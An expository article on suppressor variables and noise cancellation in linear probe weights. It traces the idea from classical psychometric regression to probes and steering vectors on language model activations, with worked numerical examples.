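# Suppressor variables and noise cancellation in linear probe weights

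## Reading a concept with a probe and adding it with a steering vector

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, the truth of a statement or a pedestrian in a street scene, inside a neural network. It multiplies each number that the network computes while processing an input by a weight, then adds the results into one score, which should be high when the concept is present. Some large weights only cancel noise in other numbers. Statisticians call a variable that helps a prediction in this way a suppressor variable. People often use the largest weights to locate the concept in the network, and suppressor variables can mislead them. The problem also matters in practice because many researchers add a probe's weights to the network's internal numbers as a *steering vector*, hoping to make the network express the concept.

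### Activations and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation* and written h. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the activation as a running sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every block up to that layer. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers, or *dimensions*, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 axes.

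To train a probe, researchers need activations with labels. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, run 2,000 Yelp reviews through language models, half of them positive, and keep the activation at the last token of each review. The network itself stays frozen. The probe computes a score

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where w is the *weight vector*, with one weight per dimension, and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no concepts, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training then adjusts w and b to make the average of log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ) small, where y is +1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the rest. An example far out on the correct side costs almost nothing, and one far out on the wrong side costs about as much as its distance. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, add a penalty on the squared length of w, the *ridge penalty*, and choose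 its size by accuracy on examples they kept out of the fitting.

A regression probe does the same for a quantity, using squared error as the loss. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fit one to predict the birth years of named people from 8,000 Llama-2-7B activations. For both kinds of probe, the loss depends only on how well the score matches the label, not on where the network represents the concept or whether the network uses it.

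The activations with a score of zero form the *decision boundary*, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and the flat equivalent in 4,096. A step d from one point on the boundary to another leaves the score at zero, so the weight vector w satisfies w·d = 0, which means w and d are perpendicular. The weight vector is therefore perpendicular to the whole boundary, and a step along it raises the score more than a step of equal length in any other direction.

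### Four reviews in two dimensions

An invented example with four reviews and two dimensions is enough to introduce the statistics. Its probe has weights (4, −3) and constant −6, so a review's score is 4h₁ − 3h₂ − 6.

| Review | Label | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | positive | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | negative | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| D | negative | 1 | 1 | −5 |

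The probe classifies all four reviews correctly, scoring the positive ones above zero and the negative ones below. On larger datasets, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. The AUROC here is 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

The *mean* is the ordinary average, 3 for dimension 1 and 2 for dimension 2. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. In dimension 1 the distances are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the variance is 2. Dimension 2 has a variance of 1. The *covariance* of two dimensions is the average of the products obtained by multiplying their distances from the mean for each example. It is positive when the dimensions tend to rise and fall together, and here it is 1. Covariance grows with the size of the numbers, so statisticians often divide it by the square root of the product of the variances.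 The result is the *correlation*, which lies between −1 and 1 and is about 0.71 here.

Part of the spread in dimension 1 comes from the difference between positive and negative reviews. Measuring each review's distance from the mean of its own class removes that part. Both variances are then 1, and so is the covariance, so the correlation is also 1. This means that any two reviews with the same label differ by the same amount in both dimensions. The table of all such variances and covariances is the *within-class covariance*, Σ_W. For Llama-2-7B it would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

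The *mean difference*, Δμ, is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. Positive reviews average (4, 2) and negative ones (2, 2), so Δμ = (2, 0). Dimension 2 has the same mean in both classes, so it has zero correlation with the label.

The *cosine* of two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The probe's weights (4, −3) and the mean difference (2, 0) have a cosine of 8/(5 × 2) = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions a much smaller cosine can be notable, because two random directions seldom have a cosine more than about 0.03 from zero.

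### Adding a vector

Steering changes what a network does without changing its weights. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, break the usual procedure into three steps: pick a concept, compute a vector for its direction in activation space, and add that vector at certain layers while the model generates text. The activation h becomes

h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

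The mean difference is a common choice for v. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) include a task in which the model should write its solutions in C++. One of their methods for making a vector is to subtract the average activation on prompts that ask for Python from the average on prompts that ask for C++. Researchers usually have to search for the strength α, because a push that is too strong damages the rest of the text. They generate text with a range of values and keep the one whose output human or model judges score highest.

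In the four-review example, adding (2, 0) to review C moves it from (3, 3) to (5, 3), where review A lies. The same step moves D to B. Real activations are never this tidy, but the aim is still to make an activation look as it would if the concept were present.

### Why reading and adding differ

A probe uses its vector to compute a score from an activation, while steering adds a vector to the activation. Both vectors have one entry per activation dimension, so swapping them causes no software error, but many different steering vectors change a probe's score by the same amount.

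Adding the mean difference to review C's activation raises its score from −3 to 5. A step of length 1.6 along the probe's own weights also raises the score to 5, but leaves the activation at (4.28, 2.04), where none of the reviews lies. The later layers of a network might respond quite differently to the two resulting activations, because they receive the whole activation and not just the score.

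The two vectors also have different units. A weight is measured in score per unit of activation, while a displacement is an amount of activation. Gao and colleagues first divide every dimension by its standard deviation so that dimensions with large numbers do not dominate the fit. To return the weights to the original units, they divide each weight by the same standard deviation, whereas a displacement would need to be multiplied by it. If a dimension has a standard deviation of 10, a weight of 1 on the rescaled data becomes 0.1 in the original units, while a step of 1 becomes a step of 10. The cosine between a weight vector and a mean difference therefore depends partly on the activations' units.

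Sadeghi and Becker find the same asymmetry when they transfer vectors between language models. They fit a linear map from model A's activations to model B's and a separate map back. The forward map transfers a displacement from A to B. Applying A's probe to B's activations requires the reverse map, because those activations must first be translated into A's space.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) distinguishes a *decoding probe*, which predicts a property from the activation, from an *encoding probe*, which predicts the activation from the property. The weights of an ordinary probe are used for decoding. The mean difference Δμ belongs with encoding. If only a review's label is known, the best guess at its activation by squared error is the mean for its class, and Δμ is the difference between the two class means.

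### One vector for both jobs

In practice, the same vector often serves for both reading and steering. In the routine that Gao and colleagues call *probe-then-steer*, one trains a probe, scales its weight vector to length 1 and adds it to the activation. They also use the probe to set the strength. Adding α times the scaled vector raises the probe's score by α times the length of w, so one can calculate the smallest push that brings the probe to a chosen probability. For review C and a target of 99.3 per cent, which corresponds to a score of 5, that push is 8/5 = 1.6, the same step as in the comparison above. The calculation guarantees the probe's output but not the network's behaviour.

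Several other studies from 2026 also use probe weights for steering. Hsu and colleagues list the weight vector of a logistic probe and the mean difference as alternative ways to extract a steering vector. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, train probes on simulated street scenes that differ in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present, and then add or subtract the probes' weights while the model describes a picture. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) scales a probe's weight vector to 5 per cent of the average activation's length before adding it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) trains probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a long list of mostly inactive features. It then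 uses the autoencoder's decoder to convert a probe's weights into a vector the size of an activation.

Some papers use different vectors for reading a concept and steering with it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trains a logistic probe to predict whether a model will call an external tool, but steers with the mean difference. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls the suspicion that probe weights steer badly "not new".

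Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, state an assumption under which reusing a probe's weights as a steering vector would be sound. Suppose an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, each multiplied by the degree to which its concept is present. A probe whose weights point along one concept's direction then picks up that concept and almost nothing of the others. On this view, a well-trained classifier's weights will line up with the concept direction, so the same vector can be used for reading and for adding. Bigelow and colleagues build their theory on this assumption, but in their experiments they steer with mean differences.

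This assumes that the directions interfere little, and the four reviews show how that assumption can fail. The step from negative to positive runs along (1, 0), while the variation that the two dimensions share within each class runs along (1, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0.71, so they are far from perpendicular. As a result, the probe gives dimension 2 a weight of −3, nearly as large in magnitude as the 4 on dimension 1, even though dimension 2 has no correlation with the label. The probe needs dimension 2 because reviews B and C both have a 3 in dimension 1 and only dimension 2 separates them. The same can happen with real measurements. Emneby and colleagues cite 2014 neuroimaging work by Haufe and colleagues, which showed that a decoder can put a heavy weight on a channel with no signal in it. If one of the largest weights can be on a dimension that carries no information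 about the concept, what can a researcher learn about the concept from the weight vector, and what will adding that vector to an activation do?

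## How an unrelated variable can improve a prediction

Decades before anyone trained a probe on a neural network, psychologists were predicting outcomes such as job success from a weighted sum of test scores. They found that a test unrelated to the outcome could still improve the prediction. They called each score a *predictor*. A predictor corresponds to one activation dimension, and the outcome corresponds to the label.

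### Horst and the pilot tests

The psychologist Paul Horst named such tests in *The prediction of personal adjustment* (Horst, Wallin and Guttman, 1941). According to *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010), he separated "prediction variables", which correlate appreciably with the outcome, from "suppression variables", which hardly correlate with it but correlate substantially with the prediction variables. Most prediction variables have a component that is irrelevant to the outcome. A suppression variable that overlaps with this component can be used to subtract it, so Horst expected suppression variables to generally have negative weights. In 1939, Mendershausen had already described "clearing variates", which have no connection with the outcome but improve the prediction through their connection with other predictors.

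The usual example is choosing trainee pilots. Suppose mechanical ability helps a person fly and verbal ability does not. The selectors measure mechanical ability with a written test, and candidates who read quickly pick up some extra points on it. Scores on a separate verbal test don't predict who will fly well, but the selectors can use them to estimate how much of a candidate's mechanical score comes from reading. They can therefore improve their prediction by subtracting part of the verbal score from the mechanical score.

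Accounts differ on where this story comes from. Maassen and Bakker (2020), in *Suppressor variabelen in padmodellen*, credit it to Horst's 1941 work and set it in the Second World War. Paulhus, Robins and colleagues, in a 2004 paper on suppressors, cite a book that Horst published in 1966. The later book fits the dates better. The US Army Air Forces' *Psychological Traits of Successful Pilots* (1943), which lists mechanical comprehension and foresight among those traits, summarises research on aviation cadets from 1942. Horst's 1941 volume contains a memorandum on prediction and national defence, so he may have had military selection in mind, but the volume came out too early to report the results of that research.

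McNemar and Meehl each worked out the mathematics in 1945. McNemar's explanation, as Maassen and Bakker present it, treats every score as a sum of many small elements. A useful predictor shares some elements with the outcome and usually has some irrelevant ones too. A suppressor, which McNemar called a "suppressant", shares only irrelevant elements with the predictor and none with the outcome.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give a nearly minimal example for a classifier. The label z is +1 or −1, and η is random noise, which they call a *distractor*. The two features are x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η. A classifier that uses only x₂ does no better than chance, and one that uses only x₁ makes mistakes when the noise is large. With weights (1, −1) on the two features, the noise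 cancels and the score is z + η − η = z, which is always correct.

### The formulas for two predictors

Cancellation is seldom this complete, and the formulas for two predictors show how much a partial overlap can do. Put the outcome y and the predictors x₁ and x₂ in standard units, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Write r_y1 and r_y2 for the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r_12 for their correlation with each other. The prediction is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and the aim is to make the average squared error as small as possible. At the best weights the errors have no correlation with either predictor, because otherwise a small change in that predictor's weight would reduce them. This condition gives two equations:

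r_y1 = β₁ + r_12 β₂

r_y2 = r_12 β₁ + β₂

Their solution is

β₁ = (r_y1 − r_y2 r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

β₂ = (r_y2 − r_y1 r_12) / (1 − r_12²).

The prediction accounts for a share R² = β₁r_y1 + β₂r_y2 of the outcome's variance. With a single predictor, R² is the squared correlation between that predictor and the outcome.

Suppose the mechanical test, x₁, correlates 0.5 with flying, the verbal test, x₂, correlates 0 with flying, and the two tests correlate 0.6 with each other. The standardized regression weights are then β₁ = 0.5/0.64 = 0.78 and β₂ = −0.3/0.64 = −0.47. The mechanical test alone has an R² of 0.25 and the verbal test alone has an R² of 0, but together they have an R² of 0.39.

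We can get the same result by first removing the part of the mechanical score that the verbal score predicts. The best prediction of the mechanical score from the verbal score is 0.6x₂, which leaves a remainder of x₁ − 0.6x₂. This remainder has a variance of 0.64, and its correlation with flying is 0.5/√0.64 = 0.625, whose square is 0.39. Multiplying the remainder by 0.78 gives 0.78x₁ − 0.47x₂, the regression above. The regression therefore uses the remainder as its single predictor, and the weight on the verbal test performs the subtraction.

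When r_y2 is zero, the second equation reduces to β₂ = −r_12β₁, so the verbal weight depends only on how much the tests overlap and how useful the mechanical test is. The −0.47 is therefore not evidence that verbal ability is related to flying. If the selectors replaced the written mechanical test with an equally predictive picture-based test that had no overlap with reading, the verbal weight would drop to zero, even though the relation between reading and flying had not changed.

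The negative sign is meaningful only when comparing candidates with the same mechanical score. If two candidates have the same score but one reads much better, the better reader probably got more of those points from reading and fewer from mechanical ability, so the regression predicts worse flying for that candidate. Wilming and colleagues describe this structure with a term from causal inference, the *collider*, which is a variable that two others both influence. Here, the mechanical score is the collider. The two variables that influence a collider can be independent in the whole population but dependent among people with the same value of the collider.

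The four reviews from the previous section are also a classical case, with dimension 2 as the suppressor. A regression on dimension 1 alone has an R² of 0.5, and adding dimension 2 raises it to 1. In the original units, the weights of the regression on both dimensions are (1, −1), as in Wilming and colleagues' example.

### Negative and reciprocal suppression

Few predictors have a correlation of exactly zero with an outcome. Maassen and Bakker call Horst's example a limiting case that real data only approximate, and later authors extended the idea to predictors that do carry some information. Lubin described *negative suppression* in 1957, and Conger added *reciprocal suppression* in 1974. In a textbook of 1975, Cohen and Cohen used the names *net* and *cooperative* suppression for much the same two situations. Maassen and Bakker take one numerical example of each type from a 1978 paper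 by Velicer:

| Type | r_y1 | r_y2 | r_12 | β₁ | β₂ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.707 | 0.800 | −0.566 | 0.320 |
| Negative | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.710 | 0.865 | −0.514 | 0.381 |
| Reciprocal | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.270 | 0.627 | 0.469 | 0.454 |

In negative suppression, both predictors correlate positively with the outcome, but one gets a negative weight. By the formula for β₂, this happens when r_y2 is smaller than r_y1 × r_12. In the table, r_y2 is 0.10, well below 0.50 × 0.71 = 0.355. Suppose verbal ability helped pilots slightly, say in talking to the control tower. The verbal test would then carry a little useful information, but it would still be more useful as a correction to the mechanical test, so its weight would stay negative. Anyone who read that weight as the effect of verbal ability would wrongly conclude that verbal ability hurts pilots.

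Reciprocal suppression cancels noise without a negative weight, so it can't be recognized from the signs of the weights. Both predictors are useful, and their irrelevant parts have opposite signs, as in x₁ = z + η and x₂ = z − η. Adding them cancels the noise and gives 2z, so both weights are positive. Each weight is also larger than its predictor's correlation with the outcome.

### Where the definitions conflict

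Once statisticians allowed suppressors to correlate with the outcome, they needed a new rule for recognising them, but they did not agree on one. Darlington proposed in 1968 to score every predictor so that it correlates positively with the outcome, and then to call a predictor a suppressor if its weight in the full population is negative. This rule covers the classical and negative types but misses the reciprocal one. Under Conger's 1974 definition, a variable is a suppressor for another predictor if including it raises that predictor's weight above its simple correlation with the outcome, regardless of the suppressor's own weight.

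Velicer objected that Conger was comparing unlike quantities, because a standardised weight can exceed 1 and a correlation cannot. Velicer compared shares of variance instead. With two predictors, suppression in his sense occurs when R² is greater than r_y1² + r_y2², meaning that the predictors together account for more variance than the sum of what each accounts for alone. Because this criterion is symmetric, it can be used to detect suppression in a pair of predictors but not to identify which one is the suppressor, as Velicer pointed out.

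Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, found a helpful way to compare the definitions. They hold r_y1 and r_y2 fixed and let r_12 vary, which produces four regions, as *New Insights into Two Predictor Suppression Effects* explains. With r_y1 = 0.5 and r_y2 = 0.3, the sum of squares for Velicer's test is 0.34, and one value of r_12 from each region gives the following:

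| r_12 | β₁ | β₂ | R² | Darlington | Conger | Velicer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.454 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.275 | no | no | no |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | −0.10 | 0.255 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.90 | 1.21 | −0.79 | 0.368 | yes | yes | yes |

Horst would have found no suppressor in this table, because both predictors correlate with the outcome. In the 0.70 row, Conger and Darlington would both report one, although the weaker predictor adds only half a percentage point to the 25 per cent of the variance that the stronger one accounts for alone. The weaker predictor's weight in that row shrinks in size from 0.30 to 0.10. This is a counterexample to a suggestion by Paulhus and colleagues that all the two-predictor types are special cases of *mutual* suppression, in which each predictor raises the other's weight. Shieh (2006), in *Suppression Situations in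 Multiple Linear Regression*, proves that every case that meets Velicer's definition also meets Conger's, but not the other way round.

In a regression with three or more predictors, a predictor's weight can be compared with several baselines. *Suppression situations in psychological research* (Tzelgov and Henik, 1991) therefore distinguishes absolute from relative suppression. Suppression is absolute when a predictor's weight is larger in the full regression than when the predictor is used alone. It is relative when adding a variable raises the weight above its value just before the addition, but not above its value when the predictor is used alone. Whether a variable is a relative suppressor can therefore depend on which other predictors are already in the regression.

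Another definition comes from the study of mediation, where a cause affects an outcome through an intermediate variable. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), whose account Pandey and Elliott follow, compare the coefficient of a cause before and after adding a third variable. If the coefficient gets smaller but keeps its sign, the third variable fits the pattern of a mediator. If it grows or changes sign, the third variable is a suppressor. In a common illustration, intelligent assembly-line workers notice more faults, which reduces their errors, but also get bored, which increases them. The two effects can cancel, so intelligence seems to make no difference until we hold boredom constant. Boredom is a suppressor here even though it causes errors, whereas verbal ability in the pilot story has no effect on flying. The algebra is the same in both stories, so we can't use a regression to tell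 them apart.

When interpreting a probe's weights, whether a dimension is related to the concept matters more than whether it is called a "suppressor". A dimension like verbal ability could have a large weight without any real connection to the concept, unlike a dimension like boredom. The classical definition separates the two cases because it requires a suppressor to have zero correlation with the outcome.

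### Are suppressors rare?

After Horst, psychologists tried to build suppressors deliberately. They wrote questionnaires to measure *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, and hoped to subtract its effect from personality test scores. Wiggins reviewed the results in 1973 and concluded, as quoted by Maassen and Bakker, that the evidence for suppressors in practical prediction "is not impressive". He found that even the successful ones improved predictions no more than an ordinary extra predictor would have. Other critics complained that suppressor effects seldom reappear in a second sample.

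The small gains are unsurprising, because R² with a classical suppressor equals r_y1²/(1 − r_12²). If the informative predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, a suppressor that correlates 0.3 with the predictor raises R² from 0.25 to only 0.27. A suppressor that correlates 0.6 with the predictor raises it to 0.39, and one that correlates 0.8 raises it to 0.69. A useful suppressor therefore has to correlate strongly with the predictor and hardly at all with the outcome, and it is hard to write a questionnaire that does both.

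In 2004, Paulhus and colleagues responded to the criticism that suppressor effects replicate poorly by presenting two pairs of traits that repeatedly act as mutual suppressors. One pair is guilt and shame, which they studied as predictors of aggression in more than 4,000 undergraduates. People who feel guilty also tend to feel shame, but guilt is associated with less aggression and shame with more. Pandey and Elliott report that the weight of guilt goes from −0.13 to −0.23 when shame is added to the regression, and the weight of shame goes from 0.10 to 0.21 when guilt is added. The other pair is self-esteem and narcissism, as predictors of antisocial behaviour. *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors* (Costello and Lilienfeld, 2021) reports a similar pattern in three samples totalling 1,487 people. Controlling for either social or economic conservatism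 strengthened the other's relation to measures such as authoritarianism and cognitive rigidity.

These studies counter the claim that suppressor effects do not replicate, but they don't answer most of Wiggins's complaint. Guilt, shame and the two kinds of conservatism all carry information about the outcome, so none of them is a suppressor in Horst's sense. Pandey and Elliott describe a closer match, a 2003 study by Walker of administrators' salaries at private educational institutions. The administrators' level of education had a correlation of 0.014 with salary, yet adding it to the regression raised R² from 0.22 to 0.36, and its coefficient was negative.

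Researchers who look for suppressors in existing data also get mixed results. In *Mapping Statistical Suppression Situations Using Structural Equation Modeling*, Shahar, Soffer-Dudek and colleagues (2021) use a looser definition, under which a suppressor may hide irrelevant variation in both of the variables being correlated. They predicted a suppressor in each of three data sets. Among 303 students, the correlation between dissociation (a detached or absorbed state of mind) and "flow" (immersion in a rewarding activity) rose from 0.10 to 0.52 once they accounted for the ability to focus. In the second data set, a correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.55, but the formal test for suppression was not significant. The third data set showed no suppression.

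### Thousands of correlated predictors

Some causes of the complaint are absent when the predictors are activation dimensions. A psychologist has to think of a suppressor and then build a test for it, whereas an activation in Llama-2-7B already has 4,096 dimensions that could be suppressors. Psychologists also discard many suppressors because, as Pandey and Elliott note, researchers often drop any predictor that has no correlation with the outcome before they run a regression. Shieh shows that automatic procedures for choosing predictors one at a time can miss suppressors too. Neither kind of selection happens when a probe is trained on the whole activation.

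Questionnaire data and model activations also differ in measurement error. Random error in questionnaire responses weakens the correlations on which cancellation depends. Maassen and Bakker, in *Suppressor Variables in Path Models*, find that suppression becomes more likely once researchers correct the suppressed variable for such error. Researchers can read activations directly from the computer's memory, so this kind of error hardly arises there.

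Maassen and Bakker point out that several predictors can act together as a suppressor, so a probe doesn't need one dimension that overlaps heavily with another. A hundred dimensions that each share a little noise with an informative one can together cancel most of that noise, although no single pair of dimensions would look unusual.

Shieh's general condition shows how strong correlations among the predictors affect suppression. For any one dimension, let R_j² be the share of its variance that the other dimensions account for. Let Γ be the correlation of the remaining, unique part with the label, divided by the correlation of the whole dimension with the label. Conger's kind of suppression occurs when Γ² > 1 − R_j². If the other dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variance, |Γ| only has to exceed about 0.32. Velicer's kind requires Γ² > 1, however high R_j² is. So suppressors may well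 be common among activation dimensions by Conger's definition and much less common by Velicer's.

Even under Conger's definition, a high correlation between two dimensions is not enough for suppression. If two dimensions each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 0.9 with each other, both get a weight of 0.26, about half of what either would get alone, because they are redundant and the probe splits the weight between them. Suppression requires the dimensions to share noise out of proportion to the signal they share. Whether a given network's activations meet this condition has to be measured.

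The worry about replication also applies to probes, because a model with more dimensions can fit more chance patterns. A regression with 4,096 weights and only 2,000 labelled reviews can match every label exactly even if the activations are random numbers, and some of its weights will then cancel noise that lines up only in that sample. Having more reviews than weights reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. By a standard formula that Shieh uses, the sampling variance of a weight is proportional to 1/(1 − R_j²), where R_j² is the share of dimension j's variance that the other dimensions predict. If that share is 90 per cent, the weight has ten times the variance it would have if the dimension were uncorrelated with the others. The correlations that allow a probe to cancel noise therefore also make its individual weights unstable. Fitting the probe with and without the suspected suppressors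 and comparing its accuracy on new examples is a better test than looking at a single weight.

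## How training a probe produces noise-cancelling weights

Training a probe gives weight to suppressors even if nobody suspects that they exist. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why with two hypothetical channels of a brain recording, each of which represents one activation dimension here. Channel 1 picks up a signal s that depends on what the person is doing, along with a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the distractor. As in the two-feature classifier from the previous section, the weights (1, −1) cancel the distractor exactly, and they are equally large even though only channel 1 contains the signal.

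The same thing can happen with one channel measured at two times. Haufe and colleagues imagine a classifier that detects whether a recording contains a response to a stimulus, using the activity just before and just after the stimulus would appear. Brain activity drifts, so the later measurement is most useful after subtracting the earlier one. The classifier may therefore put a large weight on the earlier measurement, even though it was taken before any response could occur.

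The suppressor may also contain more or less of the distractor than the informative channel. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, write the two channels as x₁ = a₁s + d₁ρ and x₂ = d₂ρ, where s is the signal, ρ is the distractor, and a₁, d₁ and d₂ are constants. Perfect cancellation requires the weights 1/a₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂). The second weight is −d₁/d₂ times the first, so the fainter the distractor is in channel 2, the larger in magnitude the weight on channel 2 must be.

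*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that blood pressure helps to diagnose. The disease is equally common at every age, but normal blood pressure depends on age. Suppose it rises by half a unit per year. A model that gives blood pressure a weight of 1 then needs a weight of −0.5 on age in years to cancel that rise. Recording age in decades makes the numbers ten times smaller, so the weight becomes −5 and the model's predictions stay the same.

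### The best weights for any number of dimensions

With thousands of dimensions and partial overlaps, nobody can find the weights by inspection, but there is a formula for them. A good score keeps the two classes far apart compared with the spread inside each class. The distance between the average scores of the classes is w·Δμ. The variance of the score within a class is wᵀΣ_W w, which is shorthand for multiplying the covariance of every pair of dimensions by both of their weights and adding up the results. *Fisher's discriminant*, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, is the weight vector that maximizes the ratio

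(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w).

Doubling all the weights leaves this ratio unchanged, so we can hold the distance w·Δμ fixed and look for the smallest variance. Suppose we change the weights from w to w + εu, where ε is tiny and u is perpendicular to Δμ. The distance stays the same, and the variance changes by 2ε u·(Σ_W w), plus a much smaller term. At the best w no such change can reduce the variance, so u·(Σ_W w) must be zero for every u that is perpendicular to Δμ. That is possible only if Σ_W w points along Δμ itself:

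Σ_W w = kΔμ, and therefore w = kΣ_W⁻¹Δμ,

where k is any positive constant and Σ_W⁻¹, the inverse of Σ_W, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by Σ_W.

Suppressors follow from the first of these two equations. Entry j of the vector Σ_W w is the covariance between dimension j and the score among examples with the same label. At the optimum, this covariance is proportional to the dimension's mean difference, so it is zero for a dimension with no mean difference. If it were not zero, a small change in that dimension's weight would reduce the noise in the score without bringing the class means closer together.

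To turn this into a formula for the weights, let C be the set of dimensions whose means differ between the classes and S the set whose means do not. Write Σ_SS for the part of Σ_W that covers pairs within S, and Σ_SC for the part that pairs S with C. For the dimensions in S, the condition is

Σ_SC w_C + Σ_SS w_S = 0,

which gives

w_S = −Σ_SS⁻¹Σ_SC w_C.

The informative dimensions contribute w_C·h_C to the score. Within a class, any variation in this contribution is noise. If we ran a regression to predict that noise from the dimensions in S, its coefficients would be Σ_SS⁻¹Σ_SC w_C, exactly the formula for w_S without the minus sign. The weights on S therefore subtract the best available prediction of the noise. Putting w_S back into the condition for the informative dimensions gives

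(Σ_CC − Σ_CS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SC) w_C = kΔμ_C.

The matrix in brackets is the covariance of what remains of the informative dimensions after this subtraction. Cleaning the informative dimensions this way and then applying Fisher's discriminant therefore gives the same scores as the full probe, just as the pilot selectors could clean the mechanical score before using it.

The formula implies that when many dimensions share a distractor, the probe's largest weight in magnitude can be on a dimension with no information about the label. Suppose ten informative dimensions all contain the same distractor η, so that hᵢ = z + η + uᵢ, where z is the label and uᵢ is noise specific to dimension i. An eleventh dimension contains only η. If each informative dimension has a weight of 1, the eleventh needs a weight of −10 to cancel the ten copies of η.

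A suppressor can also have its own suppressor. Suppose h₁ = z + η, h₂ = η + ν and h₃ = ν, where ν is another source of noise. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ removes η but introduces ν, which adding h₃ removes. The score h₁ − h₂ + h₃ equals z, so the best weights are (1, −1, 1). Dimension 3 correlates with neither the label nor the informative dimension, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the others. A researcher who looks for suppressors by checking which dimensions correlate with the informative ones would miss it.

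A faint copy of the distractor gets a large weight only if it contains little other noise. Suppose the distractor has variance 1, the informative dimension has a weight of 1, and the suppressor contains one tenth of the distractor plus some noise of its own. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the suppressor's weight is −9.9. With a standard deviation of 0.1 the weight is −5, and with a standard deviation of 1 it is only −0.1, because a large weight would add more noise than it removed. Dimensions that vary little are therefore good places to look for large cancelling weights, provided that their variation follows the distractor.

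### A useless channel with twice the weight

In a second example, Haufe and colleagues show that a suppressor can have the largest weight and that this weight can be positive. The classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so Δμ = (3, 0), and channel 2 on its own says nothing about the class. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. Haufe and colleagues picked these numbers to produce a particular weight vector. The matrix and its inverse are

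Σ_W = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

Σ_W⁻¹ = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02],

where a semicolon separates the rows and 0.063 is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30². Multiplying the inverse by (3, 0) gives (7.14, 14.29), which is proportional to (1, 2). The useless channel gets twice the weight of the useful one.

The negative covariance explains the positive sign. When noise pushes channel 1 up, it tends to push channel 2 down, so adding the channels makes the noise cancel. A regression that predicts the noise in channel 1 from channel 2 has the coefficient −0.30/0.15 = −2, and the probe's weight is the opposite, +2. Horst expected negative weights because his suppression variables overlapped positively with the tests they corrected. In general, for one informative dimension and one suppressor, Wilming and colleagues derive the ratio of weights

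w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂,

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two dimensions and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The suppressor's sign is always opposite to the sign of c, so it says nothing about whether the concept raises or lowers the dimension.

The table shows the effect of the second weight by holding the weight on channel 1 at 1 and varying the weight on channel 2. The average scores of the two classes are 3 apart in every row because channel 2 has the same mean in both classes. The last column assumes bell-shaped noise, classes of equal size and a threshold halfway between the two average scores.

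| Weight on channel 2 | Variance of the score within a class | Distance in standard deviations | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 2.97 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 3.97 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 4.63 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 3.97 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 2.97 | 6.9% |

A weight of 2 removes 59 per cent of the noise variance. A larger weight overcorrects, and a weight of 4 does no better than channel 1 alone. In a sample that Haufe and colleagues drew from these distributions, the label had a correlation of 0.83 with channel 1, 0.04 with channel 2 and 0.92 with the best score. They stress that such weights are not a sign of a bad fit. More data would not shrink the weight on channel 2, because separating the classes as well as possible requires it.

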